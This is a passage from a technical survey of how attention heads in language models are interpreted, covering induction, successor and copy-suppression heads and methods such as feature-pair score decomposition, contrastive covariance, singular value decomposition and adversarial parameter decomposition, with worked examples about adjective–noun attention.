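The 90% figure depends on what counts as a different job. The top ten features of head 5.10 all track the general subject of the text, and the survey counted the head as polysemantic because some of those subjects are unrelated. One could equally say that the head has a single job, tracking the subject. The survey could also have missed some polysemantic heads, because a head whose top ten features are related may have another job that those features don't include.

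The survey has a more basic limitation for the adjective–noun claim, because it describes what heads write and, as Kissane and colleagues point out, leaves the query-key side unexplained. Some of its descriptions use grammatical terms. Head 8.1, for example, seems to copy prepositions from earlier in the text. That task is defined by a part of speech, but copying a preposition does not require identifying which words it links.

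Counting a head's jobs also doesn't show how much each one matters. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) measured this for a head in Pythia-1.4B. Successor heads promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday", and the team first identified them using lists of numbers, days, months and letters. They then measured how much the head reduced the model's loss on 128 random passages of ordinary text. Succession accounted for only 38.2% of the reduction. The head also helped with copying, with predicting larger numbers, and with acronyms, for instance by attending to "Defense" when the next token was "OSD". Another 28.7% of the reduction fitted none of these descriptions.

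Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) surveyed GPT-2 small more recently in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, using 2 million tokens of web text. They examined how well the identity of the words alone predicts a head's average output, and ranked all 144 heads by how far they depart from that prediction. The 20 heads with the largest departures include three induction heads, five that pass on information about position, and three whose function the team could not describe with any confidence. The team treats the labels from the 2024 survey only as indications.

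This ranking would probably not help find an adjective head. It places heads that always attend to the previous word near the bottom, although their attention in any one sentence depends entirely on word order. This happens because the method averages a head's output over all occurrences of a word before comparing it with the prediction, so the errors for single sentences cancel out. Much of what an adjective head does could cancel out in the same way.

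Automatic methods suggest that single heads in newer models also do several things. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, split the matrices of heads in Llama 3.2-1B into parts and had a language model describe each part. In one layer 11 head, one part was described as relating to holidays, which fits the head's attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", and another as relating to places of origin. These descriptions need a separate check, because the same technique can produce plausible descriptions of random directions. Here, removing the holiday part weakened the attention from "pumpkin".

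### A job that nobody can state exactly

The second head with an earlier label is the answer selection head, known from research on multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is about to answer such a question, the head attends to the correct option and copies its letter. But none of the ordinary texts in which the head attends most strongly contain a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues found it active in texts that included a dialogue between two speakers and a function that classifies sentiment.

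These examples share a loose pattern. Earlier layers have marked some content as relevant, and the head attends to it when the model is about to produce matching content. But the features differ from one kind of text to the next, and the type of plot that had separated the line width head's jobs showed one continuous cloud for this head. To test whether the head had one job or many, the team multiplied the features by its key matrix. Several features for relevant content are almost unrelated in the residual stream, but the key matrix maps them close to the feature for a correct answer. In the line width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

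Luger and colleagues therefore think the answer selection head probably does one very general job, but they can't define that job precisely enough to check whether each example in a large set fits it. The adjective–noun claim is easier to test because a parser can check it against every sentence.

### Cities in the wrong country

A third head, in the middle layers of the same model, mostly attends between names of places, people and teams. Some examples did not fit the initial impression that it links things that belong together. The head attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. In a sentence Luger and colleagues wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than Modrić, who did.

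The team then generated 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one is not. In 98% of them, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. If attention were random among the cities, the foreign city would get the most about 20% of the time.

The same preference also appears in the queries and keys. The team computed a query for each country and a key for each city from separate short phrases. They subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key, and compared the directions of the resulting vectors.

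| Vectors compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Country's query and the keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| Country's query and the keys of cities elsewhere | +0.01 |
| Country and its own cities in the residual stream | +0.17 |

The vectors for a country and its cities thus start out somewhat similar, but the query and key matrices make the cosine between them negative. The size of this cosine depends partly on an arbitrary choice of parameters, as the theory section explained, but its sign doesn't, because the dot product of the query and key is the same under any such choice. The phrases contain no list of cities, so the order of cities in a list can't explain the result.

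In ordinary text, some of the head's strongest examples have nothing to do with places, and in others it attends between places in one region with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated part of what the head does with places. The 185 sentences alone would have given them a rule with 98% accuracy but no way to know how much of the head's behavior it covers.

### Why "Ivory" attends to "a"

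One example made no sense as a link between two words. In a text about a trip to Zambia, this head gave 0.87 of the attention from "Ivory", the start of "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The largest contribution to the score came from a feature for Ivory Coast at "Ivory" and a feature for Zambia at "a" (the next section explains how this was measured). The team replaced the country's name to see whether the attention would change.

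| Name in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

The attention almost disappears when the name fits the rest of the text, as expected if the head links things that don't belong together. But the median attention for the other countries is less than a third of the original, so being a different country explains only part of the attention from "Ivory".

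Luger and colleagues still had to explain how information about Zambia had reached the word "a". The name of a Zambian nonprofit, "chikumbuso", appeared earlier in the text. They searched for a head that attends from "a" to that name, and found one in an earlier layer that writes the Zambia features into the vector for "a". The later head responds to those features. This relay is like the one in induction heads, and it can't be detected from the later head's attention weights alone.

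A list of word pairs would record this as a link between "Ivory" and an article. Comparing attention weights with parsed sentences has the same weakness, because a parser relates words while a head responds to whatever their vectors contain. In "a fluffy blue creature", an earlier head may already have copied information about "fluffy" into the vector for "blue", as the hand-made head did by accident. A later head could then pass both properties to "creature" by attending only to "blue", although its weights would suggest that it had left out "fluffy". A head may also attend to an adjective because of something else that earlier layers have stored in the adjective's vector.

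Common words with little meaning of their own may be especially likely to store such information. Cho and colleagues placed 800 words in the same 128 sentence templates and compared each word's vectors across them. They measured how informative each word was by how much it changed the model's answers to 150 questions. The less informative a word was, the more its vector tended to vary with the sentence around it.

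Results from Adler and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this matters. They split each head's departure from its expected output into a part due to unusual attention and a part due to attended words whose content differs from what those words usually carry. On ordinary text, unusual content makes up about 38% of the average departure in both GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, and it is the larger part in GPT-2's head 9.8. In the eight cases where this head departed most from its expected output, it moved information about the document's topic, regardless of which word it attended to.

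### Heads with one clear description

Some heads can be described in a way that holds across ordinary text, and induction heads are the best example. They attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the model more likely to predict it next. Luger and colleagues found such heads throughout Claude 3.5 Haiku. Those in the early layers mostly need an exact repetition of the current token, while those in the middle layers can match words across languages, between opposites, or between "aunt" and "uncle".

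Features can reveal induction in these looser cases, even when the links look unrelated to one another at the level of words. For example, one head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. The query represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key represents a line break that follows an "ee" sound. Matching these sounds is looser than the matching in ordinary induction, but the head still copies in the same way, by promoting the token it attends to, in this case a line break.

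The term "induction head" covers several types of head. GPT-2 small has two in layer 5, and Kissane and colleagues showed that they need different amounts of matching text. Head 5.1 mostly responds when at least two tokens in a row repeat. When they changed the text to leave only one matching token, head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still gave that token 0.43.

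Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found another division among induction heads in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some copy one token at a time, while others copy the meaning of a whole word and attend to its last token. If the next word is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", the first kind attends to "window" and the second to "ane". Removing the second kind from Llama-2-7B made it worse at translating and producing synonyms, but not at exact copying. A few heads seem to do both.

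Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small is strong evidence that one head can have one main job. Earlier studies of narrow tasks had found that it favored wrong answers, which was hard to explain. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined the head on ordinary web text and found that it prevents careless repetition. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends from "and" to the earlier "love" and makes that word less likely, which helps the correct word, "war". This description fitted 80% of sampled cases in which the head had the most effect. When the team removed everything from the head that the description did not cover, 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions remained.

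That leaves nearly a quarter unexplained, so a head can have one main function and still do other things. "And" attends to "love" because the vector for "and" already contains the prediction "love", and with a different prediction it would attend elsewhere. So a relation between two words again doesn't describe what the head does.

Anyone can now make such checks on open models. In June 2026, Lin and Chanin announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the tool was available on the website Neuronpedia for 37 models and more than 36,000 heads. Users can rank a model's heads by several scores, including one for induction, which can be computed just by searching for repeated tokens. A similar score for adjectives would need parsed text, and the highest-ranking heads would still need the kind of examination that revealed the line width head's other functions.

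## Explaining attention scores by features of the two words

The head that attended from "Ivory" to "a" was responding to information about Zambia stored in the vector for "a". To find such causes, researchers split an attention score into contributions from features of the two tokens. The split is exact because the score is bilinear, meaning that if either vector is a sum of parts, the score is the sum of the parts' separate contributions.

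### A score as a sum over pairs

Write the residual-stream vector of token $i$ as a sum of features and a remainder:

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a + e_i$$

Here $d_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, $f_a(i)$ is how strongly that feature is active at token $i$, and $e_i$ is whatever the features fail to rebuild. Substituting this into the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; d_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_b \;+\; \text{terms containing } e_i \text{ or } e_j$$

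Each term in the sum pairs one feature of the attending token with one feature of the attended token. A term is large only if both features are active and the query-key matrix links their directions. Luger and colleagues used this sum to trace the attention from "Ivory".

The next table splits an invented score of 3.3 from "creature" to "blue" in a model that adds position signals to the residual stream. The bias is a constant vector included in every token's vector.

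| Features of "creature" | adjective | blueness | third position | bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| noun | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| fourth position | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| bias | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Total | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 3.3 |

The noun–adjective term, which is the one in the textbook explanation, is the largest but makes up less than half of the score. The 0.4 below it raises the score of adjectives whether or not the token attending to them is a noun. The bias column is the same for every token that "creature" can attend to, so it cancels in the softmax.

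The same head might score the other words like this:

| Key-side features | blue | fluffy | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| word class | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| word meaning | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| position | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| bias | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Score | 3.3 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

"Blue" scores 3.1 higher than "a", and word class accounts for 1.7 of that. It scores 1.0 higher than "fluffy", and position accounts for 0.9 of that. So the reason the head attends to "blue" depends on which word we compare it with.

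None of these terms depends on whether "blue" modifies "creature". For a head to follow the modifier rule, some term has to change when the grammatical relation between the words changes. For "old" and "hat" in a left-to-right model, that change has to come from a feature of "hat", such as one that marks a noun after a possessive.

### Aunts, opposites and bananas

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer and ranked the terms of a score by size. They chose which heads to examine by calculating how much each head contributed to the effect of a feature at one token on a feature at another.

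The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" by induction, which takes two steps. First, some heads attend from "Sally" back to the "Aunt" before it and record that the previous word was "Aunt". Their scores come mostly from "first name" features on "Sally" and from features on "Aunt" that are active on titles before names, such as "Mr." Later heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because "Sally" is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

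The first step resembles the adjective–noun account, since a name attends to its own title. But the terms show only that a name matches a title, not that the title belongs to that name. Kamath and colleagues left position out of this analysis and note that in a text with several titled names, "Sally" should attend to the most recent title.

Separate feature matches can add up in one attention score, as when the model has seen "Aunt Mary Sue" and completes a second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". "Mary" features on the query side match features for "the token after Mary" on the key side, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle match on both sides. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, are weak. They would be strong if the head merged the two cues into one direction on each side, so it must use at least two dimensions. The query-side bias also matches general name features,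 so these heads attend more to names regardless of the token they attend from.

The model completes another prompt, *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (the opposite of "small" is), with "grand". In the heads that help turn "small" into "large", "opposite" features on the query side interact with "adjective" features on the key side. So a trained head can have something like the textbook's adjective key, but these heads lack the textbook's query, because no noun is attending to its modifier. They help reverse the adjective's meaning instead of passing it to a noun.

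In a third case, the model has to say whether the color of a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from "yellow" to "banana" when the color fits, and others attend from "red" to "banana" when it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues call them concordance and discordance heads. The same heads seem to check sums such as "18+5=23". The attention from "yellow" to "banana" depends on whether bananas are yellow, though seen alone it could be mistaken for a link between adjectives and nouns. In the sentence "The color of a banana is yellow", the grammar links "yellow" to "color".

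The team tested these explanations by strengthening or weakening features only where the heads compute their scores. When they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. When they weakened the "opposite" features, the model began to predict French words close to "petit", such as "peu" and "faible". Weakening the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect. In the banana prompt, replacing one "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

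The "Sally" test required changing between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. The suspected reason is that later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending. When the attention of all the other heads was frozen, fewer than half as many changes had the same effect.

These explanations cover only the attention score. The attention weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores too, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. They label each head by its role in the prompt they studied, and don't expect that to be its only role in other text.

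Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate the terms from weights alone, which avoids relying on single prompts. For Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models, they scored every pair of features in each head of the next layer. They picked out features that would give over 95% of their attention to ten others if all features competed in one softmax. As a check, they removed such a feature from a text where it was highly active. Across models and layers, this typically changed the attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable feature did.

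Liu and Deng also found that features tied to one cluster of similar words, such as "cold" and "frozen", mostly contribute less to attention than other features, except in the early layers of Llama. A feature for adjectives in general would not be tied to such a cluster, so the features that influence attention may include grammatical ones, but they did not sort the features by grammar.

### Comparing matched and unmatched pairs

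A researcher can search a head's queries and keys for one feature chosen in advance, instead of sorting through thousands of features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) does this in four steps.

1. For each query, take a key $k^+$ that matches it in the chosen feature and a key $k^-$ that does not. The two keys should be alike in everything else.
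2. Multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key, which gives the table $q k^{\top}$. Average these tables separately for matched and unmatched pairs.
3. Subtract one average from the other. Whatever is the same in both cancels.
4. Apply a singular value decomposition, which writes the difference as a sum of direction pairs, each with a strength:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,(k^+)^{\top}] - \mathbb{E}[q\,(k^-)^{\top}] = \sum_r \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^{\top}$$

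The feature lies along the directions $u_r$ in the queries and $v_r$ in the keys. Its estimated rank, or number of dimensions, is the number of pairs $(u_r, v_r)$ needed to account for 99% of the squared size of $\Delta C$.

In the hand-made head from the first section, nouns have the query (4, 1), adjectives the key (1, 0) and articles the key (0, 1). If adjectives count as matched and articles as unmatched,

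$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

One pair of directions is enough. The diagonal entries add up to 3, which is how much higher the dot product is for adjectives than for articles. If the unmatched word is instead an adjective that modifies a different noun, both keys are (1, 0) and $\Delta C$ is zero. This is correct because this head does not distinguish a noun's own adjectives from others.

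$\Delta C$ can be nonzero even when the feature does not affect attention. If the noun's query were (1, 1), adjectives and articles would have the same score, but their keys would still differ, so $\Delta C$ would not be zero. The method therefore also needs an intervention.

### A task with known answers

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on a task where they knew the right answer. A single attention head receives 16 items, each with two hidden codes and one of ten labels. In one version, each code is a list of 1s and −1s. A selector contains the same two codes as one of the items, but in different directions, and the head has to attend to that item and output its label. The heads had 8 or 16 dimensions, and each code had between 2 and 12 numbers.

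The method recovered the length of both codes as long as they fit together within the head's dimensions. To check the directions, the team swapped the parts of two items' keys that lay in those directions. Swapping both codes moved all the attention from the correct item to the other one, while swapping the same number of random directions moved much less.

When the codes were too long to fit, the head stored them in shared dimensions (superposition). Numbers from one code then interacted with numbers from the other, and the method no longer recovered the correct lengths. Lee and colleagues do not establish how often this happens in real models.

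In the version of the task with continuous numbers, the head handled each number in a code separately, even when there was enough room to treat the code as one feature.

### Categories, order and word identity

The team then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Some heads in these models act as filters. If a prompt lists various items and then names a category, these heads attend to the items in that category. For fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, one dimension per category was enough.

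Each prompt in a second set listed nine items in nine boxes ("the jam is in Box Z") and included a question about which box held one of them. A head can find the right box by order (jam was in the second pair) or by the identity of the word "jam". To isolate identity, the researchers compared the correct box with the box that would have been correct if the question had named another item.

| What has to match | Dimensions | Effect of exchanging these parts of the keys |
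|---|---|---|
| Category | 1 for each category | moves some attention, not all |
| Order | 2 or 3 | moves some attention |
| Word identity | 9 or 10 | moves some attention |
| Order and identity together | | moves most of the attention |

Random directions had far less effect in both tasks. But some of the attention did not move, which suggests that these heads also respond to features the researchers did not define.

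The boxes are a closer parallel to adjectives than the categories are, because the model has to work out which things belong together. They also show that one head can use two cues to do this. The attention weights alone would not show how much each cue contributes.

An attention score is linear in the query, so splitting the query into parts also splits the score. Lee and colleagues split each query into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder, and calculated a score from each. In their published example, identity contributed more than order, perhaps only because it has more dimensions. Each part also somewhat raised the score of a wrong box, which is easy to miss after the softmax. If the order and identity directions overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever one the researcher removes first.

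### A version for adjectives

The earlier test sentences could be used to look for a modifier feature in the same way. In a left-to-right model, "old" has the same key in "She saw the old wool ski hat" and "She saw the old man's hat". The comparison therefore needs one key and two queries, where Lee and colleagues used one query and two keys:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[(q_{\text{modified}} - q_{\text{other}})\, k^{\top}\big]$$

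Here $k$ is the key of "old", $q_{\text{modified}}$ is the query of "hat" in the first sentence, and $q_{\text{other}}$ is its query in the second. The average would cover several hundred pairs with different adjectives and nouns. In a first-layer head the two queries are identical, so $\Delta C$ must be zero, which can be used to check the setup.

In later layers, the method might find only a feature for possessives. To rule this out, the researcher should estimate the directions from the hat sentences and test them on the phrases "small student loan" and "small business loan". Neither phrase has a possessive, and "small" modifies "loan" only in the first. If the directions represent the modifier relation, swapping the two "loan" queries' components along them should lower the attention to "small" in the student phrase and raise it in the business phrase. Swapping components along random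 directions should have little effect.

### Rules and the words that interfere with them

A list of features is still some way from a description of what a head does. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, turn feature pairs into rules for GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each head and looked for the inputs that switch each output feature on or off. They distinguish three types of rule:

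- A skip-gram rule requires one word and then another, with anything in between. For example, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" makes "English" more likely.
- An absence rule describes an exception: if the city is Montreal, "English" becomes less likely.
- A counting rule depends on how often a word occurs. One feature in the first layer is more active when "games" appears several times.

The method combines an attention score for each feature pair, which shows whether the head will attend to the word, with a value score, which shows whether attending to it activates the output feature. The 24,576 input features form about 600 million possible pairs, so the team ranked only 10,000 candidates for each output feature.

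About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most output features well, though features in later layers were harder to describe. The test was fairly easy because it compared the texts where a feature was most active with random texts where it was inactive. Few of the inactive texts would have been near misses, such as a text where the adjective modifies the wrong noun.

Absence rules cover some of the competition that Kamath and colleagues had to inspect by hand. One feature in GPT-2 small is active at "com" when "://" came earlier, as in a web address. "Twitter" gets a higher attention score from "com" than "://" does but has a slightly negative value score, so it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. More than a quarter of the features in the first layer have such a distractor, and adding distractor words to texts made the features less active. A similar search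 might find that "old" interferes with "blue" in "the old man's blue hat".

Friedman and colleagues also point out that an output feature might be active whenever the previous word is an adjective because the head attends to the previous word by position and copies its part of speech. Someone who labelled the head by this feature would call it an adjective head, although its query and key matrices respond only to position. Friedman and colleagues' search would handle such a head badly because it assumes that the same features determine where a head attends and what it copies.

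### Who chooses the features?

The main objection to these methods is that their results depend on features the researcher chose. Contrastive covariance finds only the features that the matched and unmatched pairs define, and a sparse autoencoder finds whatever features its training rewards. A head that responds to "word before a noun" could appear to respond to "adjective" if the feature list includes only "adjective".

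Lee and colleagues accept this limitation, noting that the features people choose may not be the units the model uses. They suggest looking for a method that doesn't need features chosen in advance. Their comparison with random directions shows that the directions they found matter, but another description of those directions might fit just as well.

Wynrow and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argue for learning query and key features together, because separate lists would not show which keys matter for which queries. The next section covers *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits the weights instead of the vectors.

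A third reply is to take the directions from the query-key matrix itself. Its singular value decomposition turns the score into a short sum:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_r \sigma_r\, (x_i \cdot u_r)(v_r \cdot x_j)$$

There are at most as many terms as a query has entries, and no one has to name a feature in advance. Changes to $W_Q$ and $W_K$ that leave every score unchanged also leave the query-key matrix unchanged, so these directions stay the same.

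Franco, Loughridge and Crovella studied when such directions match a model's features in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026). They trained a small model that represents 20 features in 10 dimensions, with a head that should attend when one feature is present in the query token and another in the key token. After training, the strongest pair of singular vectors matched the two features. They proved that the match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions. If features overlap, each singular vector is a version of its feature corrected to reduce the influence of the other features.

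In this experiment, however, the team trained the head directly on where to attend, while heads in language models learn only from prediction. They tested for the match indirectly in real models. If it holds, a few singular directions should account for most of a score, and they found evidence of this in GPT-2 and Pythia.

A singular vector can also combine features that a linguist would separate. The query-key matrix of the hand-made head has only one pair of singular vectors. The query vector is the noun direction, and the key vector is a mixture with weights of 0.97 for adjectives and 0.24 for articles. This mixture predicts the scores exactly, but the label "adjective" describes it only approximately.

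### Tracing what caused a head to attend

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) use these directions to find which earlier components of a model caused a head to attend to a token. They look for a small set of components and a small set of directions such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written in those directions. Because tokens compete for attention, they subtract the average score of the other tokens from the token's own score. This keeps the calculation linear but only approximates the softmax.

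Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) improved the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They treat each combination of a component and a singular direction as a separate signal and remove the strongest signals one at a time. After each removal they recalculate the actual attention weight, and they stop when it falls below a threshold. Most of the resulting circuits are two to ten times smaller than those found with the earlier method. One test uses sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and end with a phrase like "John gave the bottle to", so the next word should be "Mary". For these sentences, the average number of links in GPT-2 small's circuits fell from 639 to 154.

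A head can attend to the right word for different reasons. In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 attends to the name that should come next, whether that name appeared first or second. When it appeared second, as in "Jack and Kelly … Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads write a signal into "Kelly" that was automatically labeled "second item in a parallel pair". When it appeared first, head 9.9 relies on more general signals about repeated structure. In at least one of these cases, then, the head relies on the order of the names rather than their grammatical role. A head that always attends to the right adjective could also depend on order.

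Franco and colleagues found that, in a multilingual model, the English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task used many of the same heads but partly different signals. So finding that two languages share a head is weak evidence that the head follows the same rule in both.

Directions taken from the weights still have to be named. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal, then tested whether the description fitted the texts where the signal was strongest better than it fitted random texts. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. They call the descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive. Passing the test is also weak evidence for a grammatical relation, because a signal labelled "adjective before a noun" could pass even if the head's attention does not depend on which noun the adjective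 modifies.

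## Splitting the query and key matrices into parts

Contrastive covariance, test sentences and parsed text all start from examples that a researcher chose. A head's matrices are the same for every sentence, so they should contain the rules it applies to every sentence. If we could split the matrices into parts that each have one clear function, we could look for a part that links nouns to their adjectives without first guessing which sentences would reveal it. But any matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, and in most of them the parts have no clear function.

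### What singular value decomposition can miss

Singular value decomposition, which the previous section used, splits the query-key matrix into rank-one pieces. Each piece has one direction for the attending token and one for the attended token. Cho and colleagues compare each piece to a lock and key, because it adds to the attention score only if both tokens match their directions.

*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) gives a reason to expect these directions to be meaningful. Among all rank-one matrices of a fixed size, the product $x y^{\top}$ (with both vectors rescaled) gives the highest score to the pair of vectors $x$ and $y$. So a head that only had to match nouns with adjectives would do best with the noun direction on one side and the adjective direction on the other.

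A head with two rules is harder. The decomposition forces all the query-side directions to be perpendicular to one another, and likewise all the key-side directions. Suppose a head links nouns to adjectives and verbs to adverbs, equally strongly:

$$W_{QK} = d_{\text{noun}}\, d_{\text{adj}}^{\top} + d_{\text{verb}}\, d_{\text{adv}}^{\top}$$

All four directions have length 1, and the noun and verb directions are perpendicular. But adjectives and adverbs resemble each other, so let the cosine between their directions be 0.6. Singular value decomposition then gives these two pieces:

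| Strength | Query side | Key side |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | noun + verb | adjective + adverb |
| 0.63 | noun − verb | adjective − adverb |

Together, the two parts reproduce every attention score exactly. Neither is a rule that the head implements, and someone who inspected only the stronger part would conclude that the head doesn't distinguish nouns from verbs.

Training may remove such overlaps. Franco and colleagues gave the head in their toy model 20 pairs of features to match, out of 100 features in 50 dimensions. The features that the head used became nearly perpendicular to the others, and all of them lined up with singular vectors. When they instead held the features fixed and spread them about as unevenly as in GPT-2, the average cosine between features and singular vectors still exceeded 0.75. However, the toy model has only one head. In a language model, hundreds of heads read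 the same vectors, so an arrangement that works for one head may not work for the rest.

As part of their indirect test in real models, Franco and colleagues examined heads of Pythia-160M that help choose the right name in sentences about two people. One to four singular directions were typically enough to explain why a head attended to one token more than to the others. Rotating the directions at random removed this effect, so it depends on the particular directions. But the directions with the smallest strengths often contributed most. Cho and colleagues describe what a head does using its strongest directions, so their description can omit those that matter for a given sentence.

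Some heads may not divide this way. A head that detects repeated tokens has to compare whole vectors, and *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* predicts that such a head will use most or all of its singular directions. The method also analyzes each head separately and does not account for how the rest of the model uses the result.

### Adversarial parameter decomposition

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues instead learn the parts by training, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition.

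1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts. Each part $c$ reads along a direction $v_c$ and writes along a direction $u_c$:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

The directions need not be perpendicular, and there may be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. A remainder holds whatever the parts leave out, and training keeps it small.

2. Train a helper network to estimate how much the model needs each part at each token. This importance $g$ runs from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary).
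3. Remove the unneeded parts, wholly or partly. Each part keeps a share $m = g + (1-g)\,r$ of its strength, where $r$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A necessary part always stays whole, while a removable part can have any strength from none to full.
4. Choose some values of $r$ at random and others by an attack, which searches for the combination that changes the model's predictions the most.
5. Adjust the parts and the helper network so that the predictions survive these tests, with as few parts as possible needed at each token. A further penalty discourages parts that combine unrelated jobs and are therefore needed on many tokens.

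The attack is meant to expose invented parts. In the hand-made head from the first section, the key matrix maps the adjective entry to a key of (1, 0). A false account could replace this one rule with a part for "fluffy" and another for "blue", each mapping the adjective entry to (1, 0). If we used only the "fluffy" part at "fluffy" and only the "blue" part at "blue", both keys would be right. But both parts act on the adjective entry, so the attack can leave the "blue" part at full strength when the word is "fluffy". The account then fails because the key becomes (2, 0) instead of (1, 0).

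The correct way to split that key matrix is into one part for adjectives and one for articles, since no token needs both. The query matrix has a single part, for nouns. Pairing the noun part with each key part gives a strength of 4 for noun and adjective and 1 for noun and article, so the two relations stay separate. Singular value decomposition of the same head's query-key matrix had blended adjectives and articles into one direction.

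The attack also changes the results in a trained model. Bushnaq and colleagues studied a model that gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". With everything else switched off, six parts raised this to 0.895, but the probability fell below 0.0005 when the attack could switch the other parts back on. When they required the set of parts to withstand the attack, it grew to 150, and the attack still lowered the probability to 0.443. The six parts can produce the right word, but they don't suppress the rest of the model, which would predict something else.

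### Reading scores from pairs of parts

The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts. About 10,000 remained in use after training, and a typical token needed 205 of them.

The query matrices of the six heads in a layer form one large matrix, so a single part can affect all six. Write $u_c^h$ for the portion of part $c$ that lies in head $h$. The score in that head is then a sum over pairs of one query part $c$ and one key part $c'$:

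$$s^{h}_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{c,\,c'} (x_i \cdot v_c)\,\big(u_c^{h\top} R^{\,j-i}\, u_{c'}^{h}\big)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

The middle factor depends only on the parameters and the distance between the two tokens. It shows how strongly two parts would interact at each distance if both were active. The outer factors show how active each part is in a particular sentence.

Bushnaq and colleagues looked most closely at the second layer, which has 15 query parts and 48 key parts in use. These form 720 pairs, few enough to plot on one page. They examined four of these pairs further.

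| Query part responds to | Key part responds to | Resulting attention |
|---|---|---|
| nearly every token | nearly every token | to recent tokens, in most heads |
| nearly every token (same part) | punctuation, brackets, line breaks, "the", "and" | to boundaries, often farther back |
| linking verbs such as "is" and "seems" | "it" | from the verb to "it", mainly in one head |
| linking verbs (same part) | "there", "here", "it" | from the verb to these words |

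The labels in this table come from text. The parameters determine how strongly two parts interact, but we know that a part responds to linking verbs only because researchers looked at passages in which that part matters. The method therefore still relies on text, but it uses a large sample of ordinary writing instead of a few chosen sentences.

### Recent tokens and boundaries

The query part in the first row is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key part on 99.8%. Because both are almost always active, their interaction depends almost entirely on distance. It is strongest at short distances and becomes weak or negative farther away. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query part, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended to them. Removing any other query part made no visible difference.

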